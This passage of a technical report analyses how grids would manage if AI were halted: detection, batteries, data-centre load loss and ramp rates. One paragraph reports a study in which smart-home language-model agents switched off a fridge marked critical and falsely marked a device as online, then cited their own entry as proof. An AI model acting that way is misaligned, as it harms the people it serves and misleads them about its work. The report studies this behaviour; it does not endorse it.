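| Logistic regression with 304 inputs | 1.99% | 16.8% | 1.8 ms |
| Fixed rule based on unbalanced current | 38.3% | 19.1% | 10.2 ms |

The logistic regression missed about 280 times as many fault windows as the tree ensemble, even though their overall scores were almost the same. Even the tree ensemble raised at least one false alarm after about one in nine cleared faults. Such an alarm could disconnect a real line again just as power was returning. Requiring several alarms in a row might prevent some of these disconnections, but would also slow detection.

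The fixed rule did badly, but it is a poor stand-in for a real relay because it can't detect a fault that affects all three phases equally and doesn't use the coordinated settings an engineer would choose. The learned detectors were about 9 milliseconds faster, which is a modest gain because a breaker commonly takes another 30 to 50 milliseconds to open. The simulations left out ordinary disturbances that can look like faults, such as energizing a transformer.

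Real faults are too rare to fill this gap quickly. PSRC Working Group C43 calculates from Chinese data that a 310 km high-voltage line has about one fault a year. It adds that a protection scheme with a 99.9% success rate would still fail dozens of times a day if utilities installed it across thousands of networks.

Conventional relays make mistakes too. The same document cites a survey of four utilities in which yearly misoperation rates on 345-kilovolt equipment ranged from 9.5% to 52.6%. These percentages probably cover only the occasions when a relay operated, not the far more numerous moments when it correctly did nothing, so they can't be compared directly with the 99.9%. They do show that a second check on whether a relay was right to trip could be useful.

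### Fallen conductors and more cautious settings

High-impedance faults are the clearest case where ordinary relays are inadequate. A broken conductor may land on dry soil, asphalt or a tree, which lets little current through. On a 13-kilovolt line, the voltage to ground is about 7,500 volts. If the contact has a resistance of 500 ohms, only 15 A will flow. An overcurrent relay set at 400 A won't trip, because it can't distinguish that current from ordinary demand. The conductor stays live and can start a fire or electrocute someone.

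Engineers have tried neural networks on this problem for decades. In 1991, engineers on a project at New York State Electric & Gas trained one on more than 300 sets of field recordings, some combined to create new cases. The network clearly distinguished one real fault, a conductor that had fallen onto ice, from normal operation only after they added the current's rate of change as an input. PSRC Working Group C43 considers the project a success but gives no detection or false-alarm rate.

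More recent results also get worse as fault resistance rises. *Understanding the limits of snapshot-based fault diagnosis in distribution networks* (2026) reports that learned models using measurements with 1% error correctly classified 85% to 100% of faults below 10 ohms, but only 66% of those between 32 and 100 ohms. The other study simulated 9,022 faults, all of 10 ohms or less, so it left out the hardest cases.

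The conventional alternative to machine learning is to make relays more sensitive when a fire could spread. PG&E's *Wildfire Mitigation Plan & Related Documents* says the utility's "enhanced" settings turn off power within a tenth of a second of detecting a threat. Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026) estimates that PG&E's fast-trip programs reduced ignitions by 65%. The settings cause larger outages, although over the past few years PG&E has cut the average number of customers affected by 15% and the average duration by 29%. Together, these cuts reduce the customer-hours lost per outage by about 40%.

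These settings should keep working under a full halt, but PG&E uses a partly learned model to help decide when to turn them on. For each area less than a kilometre across, the model estimates hourly how likely a fire is to become large. Without it, PG&E could use fixed limits for wind, humidity and dryness, or keep the settings on all summer. If PG&E normally turned the settings on for 120 days a year using the model, and a fixed season lasted 180, customers would face the risk of these outages on 60 more days a year.

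### Watching for fires

PG&E's *Risk-Informed Wildfire Mitigation Strategies and Strategic Communications* (2026) describes more than 650 cameras that use AI to detect fires and alert the authorities. The guidebook's account of them gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so it doesn't show how many fires people would have missed or reported later without the cameras.

People could watch the pictures instead. If one person can follow 20 cameras, watching 650 cameras would take 33 people at a time, or about 165 staff to cover every hour of the week. PG&E already staffs a hazard centre with experts in weather and fire science, but they have other work. A more realistic fallback is to watch only the 100 cameras in the most dangerous places, which would take about 25 staff, and rely on emergency calls and patrols elsewhere.

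PG&E credits its whole wildfire programme with 72% fewer ignitions in 2025 than in 2017. That percentage probably covers only some kinds of ignition. Filsinger Energy Partners counted 879 ignitions from PG&E's equipment in 2025. A 72% fall to 879 would mean about 3,100 in 2017, far above the peak of 1,382 that Filsinger gives for 2021. The programme also includes burying lines, insulating them and trimming or removing over 1.5 million trees, so most of the improvement could have come from measures that a halt wouldn't affect.

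Mapping dangerous areas may not require complex software either. PG&E's guidebook describes a University of Alberta model that uses public satellite data and focuses on where hazardous trees are dense. In two Alberta towns, its results were very similar to those of more complex models that use weather data.

### Finding a fault after the power goes out

After a relay disconnects a line, a crew has to find the damage. The distance calculation works well on a transmission line with no branches. Another conventional method times the electrical waves that a fault sends in both directions at close to the speed of light. If one wave reaches its end of a 100 km line 0.1 milliseconds before the other reaches the opposite end, it has travelled about 30 km less, so the fault is about 35 km from the end it reached first.

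Both methods are less useful on distribution lines, where a fault 3 km away could be on any of several branches. Learned models can look for patterns that distinguish the branches, but much of the evidence comes from simple simulations. One tree ensemble had an average error of 54 metres, but on a simulated line with no branches. A somewhat more realistic test simulated faults on a 118.5 km transmission line in Vietnam and replayed them through a physical relay. Oelhaf and colleagues report that a neural network reduced the relay's average location error from 0.92% to 0.42% of the line's length, or by about 600 metres.

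Without a learned model to narrow the search for a fault, crews fall back on patrolling the line. If a model narrows the search from 12 km of line to 2 km, a crew inspecting 5 km an hour might need 24 minutes instead of almost two and a half hours. Crews can't see a fault on an underground cable, so they have to disconnect and test one section at a time.

Sensors on the poles can also help. In July 2024, a PG&E worker responding to an alert from one found vegetation smouldering on a live line (Plumas Sun, 2025). This led to the line being switched off before a fire started. An assessor should ask whether such a sensor can still send a simple threshold alarm when its machine-learning model is off.

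Utilities also use machine learning models to predict where storms will cause outages, so they can send crews there beforehand. Nazari, Varmazyari and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience*, warn that accuracies above 90% often come from easier tasks, such as predicting only whether an outage will occur. Scores below 80% are typical when a model must predict further ahead or in more detail. Without these models, managers would use weather forecasts and records of past storms to decide where to place crews.

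### Transformers and maintenance

One of the best conventional methods of detecting faults in transformers is to test their insulating oil. The oil breaks down when it overheats or an arc passes through it, and the gases that form indicate what went wrong. The Duval triangle diagnoses the fault from the proportions of three gases. If a sample contains 150 parts per million of ethylene, 40 of methane and 10 of acetylene, the shares are 75%, 20% and 5%. A technician can find that combination on a printed copy of the triangle, where it falls in the zone for severe overheating, above about 700°C.

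*Power Transformer Health Index and Life Span Assessment* (2025) lists a method combining machine learning with several sensors at 90% accuracy. The method detected 89% of problems, and 87% of its warnings were correct. The share of correct warnings could be much lower in service, because most transformers are healthy. If half the test cases were faulty, the method would have given false warnings for about 13% of the healthy transformers. In a fleet of 1,000 with ten faulty units, it would find about nine of the ten but raise more than 130 false warnings. Staff would still have to take further oil samples.

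If machine learning were halted, utilities could return to testing oil and servicing equipment at fixed intervals, and use alarms to detect high temperature or gas levels. This would miss some fast-developing problems and waste money servicing healthy equipment. PG&E may lose little at first. Its machine-learning models of equipment health were still only planned in February 2026, according to the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety's *Energy Safety Issues Approval of Pacific Gas and Electric's 2026-2028 Wildfire Mitigation* (2026).

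Judging by PG&E's records, repairs can be a bigger problem than detection. In 2023 and 2024, the company spent $356.9 million on emergency replacements in substations, about twice the approved amount. It spent about 35% less than budgeted on planned replacement of switchgear, breakers and batteries, including only about $43,000 of the $6.9 million budgeted for replacing batteries before they failed. Batteries power relays and breakers when a substation loses its normal supply, so neglecting them could threaten fault clearing more than stopping machine learning would.

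### Drone photos, satellites and trees

Drones and satellites produce more pictures than inspectors can easily examine, and machine learning models can pick out those that seem to show a broken part or a tree too close to a line. PG&E has introduced AI to help identify equipment and abnormal conditions in images, and monitors vegetation near transmission lines by satellite. Filsinger's summary gives no detection or false-alarm rates for either program.

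Without machine learning, people can inspect photos of power lines or walk the lines themselves. If a utility takes 2 million photos a year and an inspector can check 100 an hour, the work takes 20,000 hours, or about 12 full-time jobs. A large utility can afford to hire 12 people, but training them to recognize a cracked insulator takes time.

Crews can't always cut a dangerous tree once it has been found. In February 2026, PG&E had about 167,185 active "constraints", or obstacles to vegetation work, and about 40,000 of them were more than 360 days old. Environmental permits were the largest category, at 35%. Improving or losing image recognition wouldn't change how long those permits take.

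### Synchronized measurements and alarms

Phasor measurement units record voltage, current and frequency with precise time stamps, typically 30 or 60 times a second in the United States. This is fast enough to capture disturbances that SCADA misses, and machine learning models can sort those disturbances by type. *Learning-Based Real-Time Event Identification Using Rich Real PMU Data* (2020) notes that most earlier studies had used simulated data, partly because real measurements and matching event logs were hard to get.

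Those logs can be very incomplete. During one project at a utility in the south-western United States, researchers had 1,013 usable disturbances recorded by the utility's units between 2007 and 2010, but its log explained only 84 of them. They trained a model on 3,495 simulated events and tested it on 81 real ones. The model identified all 58 faults among the real events, but with so few cases its true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%.

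In further tests on simulated events, the model confused the loss of a generator with a large load switching on, since both lower voltage and frequency. The researchers separated the two with a calculation based on grid physics. That calculation would still be available in a full halt, as would simple alarms for low voltage or a rapid change in frequency, though engineers would have to work out what triggered an alarm themselves.

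Some automatic sorting is possible without training a model. *Fault Inception Detection in Real-World Disturbance Data for Power System Protection* (2026) describes a statistical method for finding when a fault began. Its developers ran it on 12,053 recordings from the French grid and checked its performance on 300 events they had reviewed by hand. The study is better evidence for analysing faults afterwards than for tripping breakers.

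Control rooms have a related problem, because one storm can set off hundreds of alarms within minutes. Research tools now use language models to summarize these alarms. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) cites one called ALLARMA. In 2023, PSRC Working Group C43 still classed alarm processing as a potential use. There is too little public evidence to estimate how many important alarms such tools miss.

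Conventional alarm software follows a set of rules. It puts the most serious alarms first, groups those from the same substation and hides those that just follow from another. If a breaker has disconnected a line, for example, the operator doesn't need a separate low-voltage alarm from every meter on it. Engineers have to update the rules whenever the network changes. If the rules had gone out of date, operators would face a much longer list of alarms during the first storm after a halt. The same would be true after a general-model halt if a language model had been sorting the alarms.

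### How the cost grows with time

The effects of halting machine learning would be small on the first day, unless the halt came during dangerous fire weather, but they could grow. Suppose a utility with a million customers has 2,000 distribution faults a year, each affecting 500 customers, and losing its learned models adds half an hour to each repair. Suppose it also takes 2 million inspection photos a year but has enough staff to check only half, and one photo in 1,000 shows a defect that needs urgent repair.

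| Time since the halt | Extra outage time per customer | Photos waiting | Urgent defects in those photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 5 seconds | 2,700 | 3 |
| One month | 2.5 minutes | 83,000 | 83 |
| One year | 30 minutes | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

For comparison, PG&E's customers lost power for an average of 224 minutes in 2025, excluding days with major events. The extra half hour would be noticeable but well within the range of recent years, since the average was 276 minutes in 2024.

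The fire risk from missed defects would grow faster than the backlog, because old defects remain while new ones appear. After a year there would be 12 times as many defects as after a month, and on average they would have been there about 12 times as long, so the total exposure would be nearly 150 times as large.

Old defects also tend to get worse. When Filsinger's inspectors checked 400 structures with open repair orders, they referred 19 to PG&E for another look, and PG&E raised the priority of five of the orders. All five dated from 2019 to 2021, and none of the orders from 2024 or 2025 led to a referral. A utility short of inspectors should start with the oldest open orders and lines in the areas with the highest fire risk.

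## How an AI halt would change batteries, flexible demand and data-centre load

A system operator can replace its own forecasts and a utility can hire more inspectors, but neither runs the batteries, car chargers and data centres that other people connect to the grid. Machine-learning models control some of this equipment, so a halt would change how much power it supplies or uses. The operator might learn of the change only from a shift in the grid's frequency.

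The scope of the halt matters more for data-centre load than for any control-room function. If only grid companies stopped using their learned models, data centres would keep running and their demand would stay the same. If the halt covered all AI, the computers that run AI models would suddenly lose much of their workload. Halting large general-purpose models could have nearly the same effect, because they probably account for most AI computing. That would hardly affect control-room software but could still remove thousands of megawatts of demand.

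### Batteries that sell through bidding software

A grid battery earns money by charging when power is cheap, discharging when it is expensive, and selling reserve. Many owners leave the bidding to software, which typically forecasts prices, often with a learned model, and then uses an optimizer to turn the forecast into bids. A full halt would stop only the forecast. The owner could instead give the optimizer yesterday's prices or the price forecasts that some market operators publish.

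The share of battery capacity that depends on learned bidding has not yet been confirmed for Australia, Texas or California. Market operators receive every bid, but a bid doesn't show how it was calculated. If a battery's bids change every few minutes all night, the bidding is almost certainly automated, though the software could be an ordinary optimizer rather than a learned model. An assessor would have to ask the companies that submit the bids how they calculate them.

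The size of the Texas storage fleet limits how much capacity an AI halt could affect there. *ERCOT Operations* (Butler, 2026) reports 19,693 MW of installed storage as of March 2026 and a record output of 10,515 MW that month. Each 10% of installed capacity that relies on learned bidding is therefore about 2,000 MW.

These batteries wouldn't all stop at once, because bids already in the market generally stand until someone replaces them. The bigger risk is that those bids go out of date. Suppose a 100 MW battery holds 200 MWh, and its last bid before the halt was to sell at any price above $50 per MWh. If the afternoon price stays at $60, the battery will be empty within two hours and have nothing left to sell during an evening peak at $300.

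As a simple fallback, a battery owner could submit a standing pair of prices, such as buying below $30 and selling above $150, and let the dispatch solver decide when to use the battery. This would earn less than bidding with a good forecast, but it is safer for the grid than a fixed timetable. If 5,000 MW of batteries were all scheduled to start discharging at 6 p.m., the operator would have to absorb the output of five large power plants in the same minute.

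System operators already send output instructions to large batteries, and can normally override the owner's bids in an emergency. A battery's automatic response to frequency usually runs on fixed logic in its power electronics, so it should survive a full halt. An assessor should ask what the site does if it stops receiving instructions, since the battery might hold its last output until it runs empty, or drop to zero and immediately remove its power from the grid.

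### Virtual power plants and smart chargers

A virtual power plant is a group of small devices, such as home batteries and water heaters, that a company controls together over the internet. If the control software stops, each device usually returns to its own settings. Suppose 50,000 home batteries can deliver 5 kilowatts (kW) each, or 250 megawatts (MW) together. On their own settings, they might supply only the 1 kW that each home is using, and the grid would lose about 200 MW of the expected 250 MW.

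Smart-charging software spreads car charging across the night. Without a schedule, many chargers start as soon as the driver plugs in, which could add to demand at the evening peak. If 40,000 drivers plug in 7 kW chargers in the early evening, they add up to 280 MW to the peak. A midnight timer would avoid the peak, but if 100,000 cars used one, all 700 MW could switch on at once. A random delay of up to 30 minutes in each charger would slow that increase to about 23 MW a minute, and needs no learned model.

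Some households now use language models to run their devices. *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) tested nine models on a simulated home before, during and after a power cut. With the original instructions, the best model repaired 96% of the faults after power returned, and the worst repaired 20%. One model turned off a fridge marked as critical. Another marked a disconnected device as online, then used its own entry as proof that the device worked. A home that lost such an agent would return to thermostats, timers and fixed automations, which are less capable but easier to predict. Some of the models can run on a home computer and would keep working during an outage at an AI provider.

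Operators can seldom instruct a single charger or home battery. Butler describes several arrangements in Texas that reach larger customers and groups of small ones:

| Equipment | Likely behaviour when learned software stops | Can the operator instruct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Grid battery | Last bid stands | Yes, through dispatch |
| Virtual power plant | Devices return to their own settings | Usually only through the company that runs it |
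| Smart charger | Charges at once or follows a timer | Usually not |
| Controllable load in Texas, including groups of sites under 10 MW each | Depends on the site's controls | Yes, through dispatch |
| Emergency-response load in Texas | Depends on the site's controls | Yes, with a response in 10 or 30 minutes |

An instruction is useful only if the equipment can still carry it out during a halt. A company that uses a learned model to divide an order for 50 MW among thousands of homes needs a simple backup rule, such as an equal share for each home. It should test that rule with the model switched off.

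### How much computing load could disappear

Data centres in the United States used 31 gigawatts (GW) in 2025 and will need 66 GW in 2027, according to a Goldman Sachs forecast that Utility Dive reported in June 2026. Their share of the summer peak would rise from 4.1% to 8.5%. Growth at a constant percentage rate would put the 2026 figure at about 45 GW.

Some data-centre demand comes from work other than AI, and a site still draws power after its models stop. Chernyakhovskiy assumes that a data centre most likely uses 70% of its computing capacity and draws 1.3 MW in total for each megawatt its computers use, mainly because of cooling. A site with 1,000 MW of computers would then draw 910 MW. If idle computers still need 200 MW, stopping the models would cut demand by 500 MW at once and by another 150 MW as the cooling slowed. The remaining 260 MW would disappear only if staff shut down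 the site.

Assuming AI accounts for a third to a half of data-centre demand, a nationwide halt would remove roughly 11,000 to 16,000 MW. The reduction would be spread over three large, nearly independent grids, but concentrated in a few places. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) includes figures from Dominion, the utility that serves northern Virginia, showing that data centres in Loudoun County alone have reached 4,248 MW and a neighbouring group 2,186 MW.

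### What happened when data centres dropped off in Virginia

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a surge-protection device failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia. Relays cleared the fault correctly, then reclosed the breakers to try to restore the line. According to NERC's *Incident Review*, these attempts produced six faults in 82 seconds, each lasting 42 to 66 milliseconds. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all of it from data centres.

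The data centres' own backup systems, not utility equipment, had disconnected them. These systems take over when the voltage dips, and battery-based ones normally return the load to the grid once it recovers. But at some sites, three dips within a minute trigger a switch to backup power that lasts until somebody reconnects the site by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of load left the grid for hours. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, reports that the loss came from about 60 points, none larger than 85 MW. An operator watching only for the failure of one huge site would have missed the risk.

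Frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7% above its nominal level because lightly loaded lines need less voltage support, so operators switched off some of the capacitor banks that provide it. NERC concluded that neither rise was dangerous.

A much larger loss followed on 22 July 2026, again after a line fault that relays cleared correctly. PJM says the loss of the first 2,970 MW raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. The net loss was about 3,800 MW. PJM lowered generation and brought its area control error back within limits in nine minutes. The data centres returned within half an hour.

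A similar loss of demand has a much larger effect on a smaller grid. *ERCOT Large Load Loss/Reduction Events 2020-2024* (Gravois, 2025) describes a west Texas fault that cut demand by about 1,560 MW, mostly from ordinary industrial and other customers.

| Event | Demand lost | Highest frequency | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Texas, December 2022 | 1,560 MW | 60.235 Hz | About 12 minutes |
| Virginia, July 2024 | 1,500 MW | 60.047 Hz | About 4 minutes |
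| Virginia, July 2026 | 3,800 MW | 60.092 Hz | Control error within limits in 9 minutes |

Frequency rose five times as far in Texas as in Virginia in 2024, after almost the same loss of load. The rise in Texas was almost exactly 0.23 Hz, which is how far NERC's figures predict frequency would fall after an equal loss of generation.

An orderly AI halt would differ from these events because no fault would disturb the voltage first, and the sites would stay connected. But the second wave in 2026 suggests that if thousands of megawatts of AI computing stopped together in northern Virginia, the rising voltage could make neighbouring data centres disconnect, including those that run banking or hospital systems and no AI.

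### Limits on sudden load loss

ERCOT believes the Texas grid can lose up to 3,200 MW of demand at once without risking frequency instability. In September 2025, it had assumed a limit of 2,600 MW (ERCOT, 2025). *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (ERCOT, 2026) identifies four groups of large customers whose lost demand could exceed the new limit in a single disturbance if they were using their full approved capacity. None of the groups was using that much in June 2026.

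The limit depends on how far power plants can reduce their output. ERCOT's *FAQ* (2025) says the original study used grid conditions from 2:47 a.m. on 12 March 2024, when the grid had the least room for reductions of any suitable case in the records. Batteries provided 582 MW of that room. The battery fleet has grown since, so the same hour might be less difficult today. In its coverage of the Virginia events, POWER Magazine also notes that machines already at minimum output can't go any lower.

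*PGRR 122 Reliability Performance Criteria for Loss of Load* (Huang, 2026) proposes writing the 3,200 MW limit into ERCOT's planning rules. If a group of customers might exceed the limit, ERCOT could restrict new connections or reduce the group's consumption in real time. Huang finds that new transmission equipment wouldn't solve the problem in most of the cases tested, and that paying for a faster downward response wouldn't be effective either. A separate rule already bars new projects from connecting in a way that would let one failure directly cut off more than 1,000 MW.

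NERC took several steps in 2026:

- On 4 May it issued its highest level of alert about computing loads, with seven actions for grid companies. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that demand was falling or oscillating within seconds, which left little or no time to respond.
- Grid companies had to answer 33 questions by 3 August. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) notes that the data planners should request includes ramp rates, meaning how fast a site's demand can change.
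- New standards passed their final industry ballot by mid-October. Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, reports that they would cover computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more.
- In November, NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC, according to Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*.

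This first set of standards doesn't require data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances. Wharton expects NERC to add that requirement in 2027. Texas has had such a rule since 1 August 2026, although ERCOT's *New Ride-through Requirements for Large Computational Facilities* (2026) says some older sites are exempt.

Even a strict rule on how data centres respond to changes in voltage or frequency wouldn't prevent a sudden AI halt from upsetting the grid, because in a halt the owner stops the computing on purpose. Requiring data centres to follow the grid operator's instructions would help more. *Talk with Texas RE* (Thomas and Zhao, 2026) lists a draft NERC standard on this subject, which also covers communication between data centres and control rooms. An assessor should check whether the final version lets the grid operator control how quickly a data centre shuts down.

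### How fast frequency would rise

If demand disappears, the power that generators were producing for it goes into speeding up their rotors. The initial rate of change is:

Hz per second = lost demand × 60 ÷ (2 × stored rotational energy)

For a loss of 2,600 MW on a grid with 150,000 MW-seconds of stored energy:

2,600 × 60 ÷ (2 × 150,000) = 0.52 Hz per second

The factor of two arises because rotational energy increases with the square of speed. In one second the surplus adds 2,600 MW-seconds, or about 1.7% of the stored energy. Speed therefore rises by about half that percentage, 0.87%, which is 0.52 Hz on a 60 Hz grid.

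The stored energy varies with the number of large machines running. ERCOT (2026) used about 201,000 MW-seconds in the main case of a January study and about 174,000 in a case with 22 fewer generators.

| Demand lost | 150,000 MW-seconds | 174,000 MW-seconds | 201,000 MW-seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MW | 0.20 Hz/s | 0.17 Hz/s | 0.15 Hz/s |
| 2,600 MW | 0.52 Hz/s | 0.45 Hz/s | 0.39 Hz/s |
| 3,200 MW | 0.64 Hz/s | 0.55 Hz/s | 0.48 Hz/s |

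At 0.52 Hz per second, frequency would pass 60.4 Hz in less than a second if nothing responded, but governors and batteries would slow the rise and then stop it. Frequency would settle about 0.38 Hz too high, based on NERC's figure for Texas of 0.148 Hz per 1,000 MW. The rise would be about 0.63 Hz if the grid provided only the minimum response listed by Texas RE, the state's reliability monitor (412 MW per 0.1 Hz). Power plants have protection that disconnects them if they run too fast. If several disconnected at once, the surplus could become a shortage.

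### A ramp that generators can follow

The safe pace for a staged halt depends on how large an imbalance the grid can tolerate and how long power plants take to respond:

Ramp = tolerable imbalance ÷ response time

Suppose a grid the size of Texas can comfortably tolerate an imbalance of 500 MW and, in the worst case, no plant responds until the next five-minute dispatch. The ramp is then 500 ÷ 5 = 100 MW a minute. Plants with a total capacity of 10,000 MW could follow it if each lowered its output by 1% of capacity a minute, which is a modest rate for gas plants.

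| How 2,600 MW of demand stops | Time taken | Largest imbalance | Initial rate of frequency change | Rise after governors respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | Seconds | 2,600 MW | 0.52 Hz/s | 0.38 Hz |
| Five equal blocks, five minutes apart | 20 minutes | 520 MW | 0.10 Hz/s | 0.08 Hz |
| 100 MW a minute | 26 minutes | 500 MW | 0.02 Hz/s | 0.07 Hz |

PJM's recovery in July 2026 suggests that this pace is cautious. PJM was serving nearly 100,000 MW when its area control error peaked at 3,928 MW. The error came back within limits in nine minutes, so it fell by an average of at most about 440 MW a minute. For a grid serving 50,000 MW, the equivalent is about 220 MW a minute, slightly more than twice the proposed ramp. Some of PJM's recovery may have come from data centres returning, so planning for half that rate seems sensible.

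Shutting down 6,000 MW of AI computing at 100 MW a minute would take an hour. On a windy spring night it could take longer, because many plants would reach their minimum output and have to shut down. Operators could also quickly reduce wind and solar output and tell batteries to charge. This is another reason for a standing battery bid to include a price for buying power. If the last learned bid only offered to sell, the battery would sit idle while the grid had too much electricity.

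The ramp also has to suit each area. In northern Virginia, operators would want to switch off capacitor banks as demand fell and alternate between groups of data centres to keep the voltage within limits. They would need a network study to set the pace there, since the frequency calculation doesn't cover voltage.

A government that wanted to stop a dangerous AI model might not accept an hour's delay, and it wouldn't have to. A data centre can stop a model immediately and reduce its power use gradually by running meaningless calculations on the same processors or by charging its own batteries. Neither method needs a machine-learning model, but the site must have the software ready. Switching the whole site to its backup generators would be the worst response, because all of its demand would leave the grid at once, as happened in Virginia.

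Data centres and grid operators are developing ways to coordinate smaller reductions. Utility Dive reports modelling at Boston University in which AI sites could vary their demand by 18% to 55% of average power and still meet their service requirements. The company Emerald AI passes requests from utilities to data centres, within limits that both sides set in advance. ERCOT was building a system to send such instructions to large customers, with a first version due in June 2026 for sites that share a connection with a power plant. An assessor should check whether any of these systems relies on a learned model, since an AI halt could then disable it when it is needed to coordinate reductions.

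### The capacity that lower demand frees

Once the grid has adjusted to lower demand, it is easier to run without learned forecasts. A plant that has reduced its output by 100 MW can raise it again by 100 MW, so the reduction creates reserve. On the invented grid with moderate wind and solar power, larger forecast errors required about 1,390 MW of extra reserve. Losing 2,600 MW of AI demand would free almost twice the extra reserve required.

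The effect on the risk of a shortage is larger still. With 2,500 MW of spare capacity, that grid had a 2.2% chance of running short in a given hour before the halt and 7.1% after it. Adding the 2,600 MW to the spare capacity would cut the chance to about 0.1%, assuming normally distributed errors. A load reduction of a little over 900 MW would offset the worse forecasts. A grid with a lot of AI computing could therefore be safer during a complete AI halt than before it, as long as it got through the first hour.

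This gain disappears if only the grid's own models stop and data centres keep running. Spare plants in Virginia can't help Texas, and full transmission lines may keep them from helping even the next state. Low prices could lead owners to shut down plants that the operator was counting on. At first, forecasters would also have to subtract the missing demand by hand.

The same demand would return when the halt ended. In its review of the 2024 event, NERC warns that reconnecting large loads too quickly can also cause problems, because generation has to rise at the same pace. By then some plants would have been off for days and might need eight hours to start. Data-centre owners should agree on a restart schedule with the grid operator at least a day ahead, in time for unit commitment, and increase their demand no faster than they reduced it.

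## What happened when control centres lost their software

No grid operator is known to have switched off all its machine learning, either in an emergency or as a test. The closest routine test is a drill described in ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 713* (2015). Staff take the Texas energy management system off automatic generation control without warning, and a company that schedules power plants has five minutes to start holding the grid's frequency itself. Each of these companies must do the drill at least every three years. The drill stops fixed-logic software, so for a few minutes it is harsher than a full halt to machine learning would be, but it doesn't test forecasts.

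The other evidence comes from control centres that lost their software by accident or through an attack. Losing the EMS or SCADA is usually worse in the first hour than losing learned models, because operators can no longer see the current state of the grid. But most of these outages were short, and getting through an hour without an EMS doesn't show that an operator could schedule power plants for a month with worse forecasts.

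### How often control rooms lose part of the EMS

North American control centres lose EMS functions fairly often. NERC analysed 220 events from 2018 to 2020, each lasting at least 30 minutes. None of them led to a loss of power plants, transmission lines or customer load.

| Function lost | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|
| State estimation or contingency analysis | 103 | 47% |
| SCADA | 77 | 35% |
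| Equipment that links substations to SCADA | 25 | 11% |
| Data links between control centres | 13 | 6% |
| Automatic generation control | 2 | 1% |

The 77 SCADA failures are the most informative, because an operator without SCADA can't see or operate breakers remotely. The grid got through them because governors and relays act locally, and because the N−1 margin allows it to lose any one major component and keep running. Neighbouring operators and regional coordinators may also still be able to monitor the affected area.

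No load was lost in the 220 events, but if the events were independent, the true chance of losing load could still be as high as about 1.4% per event. The chance is probably higher in a storm or a heat wave, when lines are more likely to fail and there is less spare capacity.

The median outage lasted 60 minutes in 2018 and 2019 and 62.5 minutes in 2020. Since NERC counted only outages of at least half an hour, the typical EMS failure is probably shorter. Reported events fell from 88 in 2018 to 58 in 2020, but this is weak evidence of improvement. From April 2019, a revised standard made clear that US operators had to report only a complete loss of monitoring or control, and many apparently stopped reporting partial losses. SCADA failures rose from 24 in 2019 to 30 in 2020.

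NERC traced 67 of the 203 events it had fully processed to management and organization, a category that includes poor planning of changes. Both failures of automatic generation control came from bugs in routine software updates. An order to remove every learned model from a control room within days would require many hurried changes to the same software, and one of them could take down the EMS. It would be safer to switch off a model's output and leave the program installed until staff have tested a version without the model.

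Newer figures may exist, because NERC's *RSTC Agenda September 11 2024* (2024) lists an updated guide to EMS losses for approval. Outages have continued. NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) announces lessons from a SCADA failover and a loss of telecommunications.

### The Texas outage of July 2016

ERCOT's energy management system failed completely at 11:41 a.m. on 7 July 2016. It was down for 24 minutes and then ran in a degraded state for another 78, according to Dyer, a policy analyst for a coalition of Texas cities that buy electricity together. The year comes from ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2016), which lists the event. A technician had apparently loaded test data into the live system by mistake.

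ERCOT immediately told the companies that schedule power plants to ignore the bad data and keep the plants' output where it was. ERCOT said afterwards that there had been no risk of a blackout.

Holding output steady works only for a while. Suppose demand was rising by 2,000 MW an hour, which is plausible for a summer morning in Texas. After 24 minutes, production would be 800 MW short, and frequency would be about 0.12 Hz low if only governors and slowing motors responded. After the full 102 minutes, production would be 3,400 MW short and frequency about 0.5 Hz low, assuming the governors still had spare capacity. Somebody has to start adjusting output long before then.

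ERCOT had prepared for this, and the contents list of its manual (ERCOT, 2015) shows separate procedures for losing economic dispatch, automatic generation control, or both. In the mode that ERCOT practises in its drill, one company raises and lowers the output of its own plants to hold frequency at 60 Hz. This requires a frequency meter and a telephone, but no view of the network. Dyer doesn't say whether ERCOT used this mode on 7 July.

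The timing of the EMS failure may have helped operators. ERCOT issued 17 notices that month, nine of them because a key reserve had fallen below 3,000 MW (ERCOT, 2016). If the EMS had failed during one of those periods, operators would have had less reserve to cover a mismatch between production and demand.

The outage disrupted the market more than the grid. A director at the power company NRG called it "pure chaos" for traders, who rely on EMS data to make pricing decisions. ERCOT's stakeholders were considering a rule that would use the last good price for the first 15 minutes after a dispatch failure. Halting all machine learning shouldn't cause this problem, because the dispatch solver would keep producing prices.

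### Ohio in August 2003

A software failure preceded the North American blackout of 14 August 2003. The joint US-Canadian task force that investigated the blackout reported in 2004 that the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working at 2:14 p.m. The operators didn't know it had failed, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three of the area's high-voltage lines sagged into trees and tripped. All three were carrying less than their rated power, but each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. At 4:06 p.m. another major line tripped, and within about seven minutes the failure had spread across parts of eight US states and Ontario. It cut off about 61,800 MW of load and affected some 50 million people.

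MISO, which oversaw reliability in the region, should have provided a second view of the grid, but its state estimator wasn't working properly for most of that afternoon. An analyst had turned off its automatic runs to fix a problem and forgotten to turn them back on. MISO therefore had no reliable contingency analysis it could use to warn FirstEnergy.

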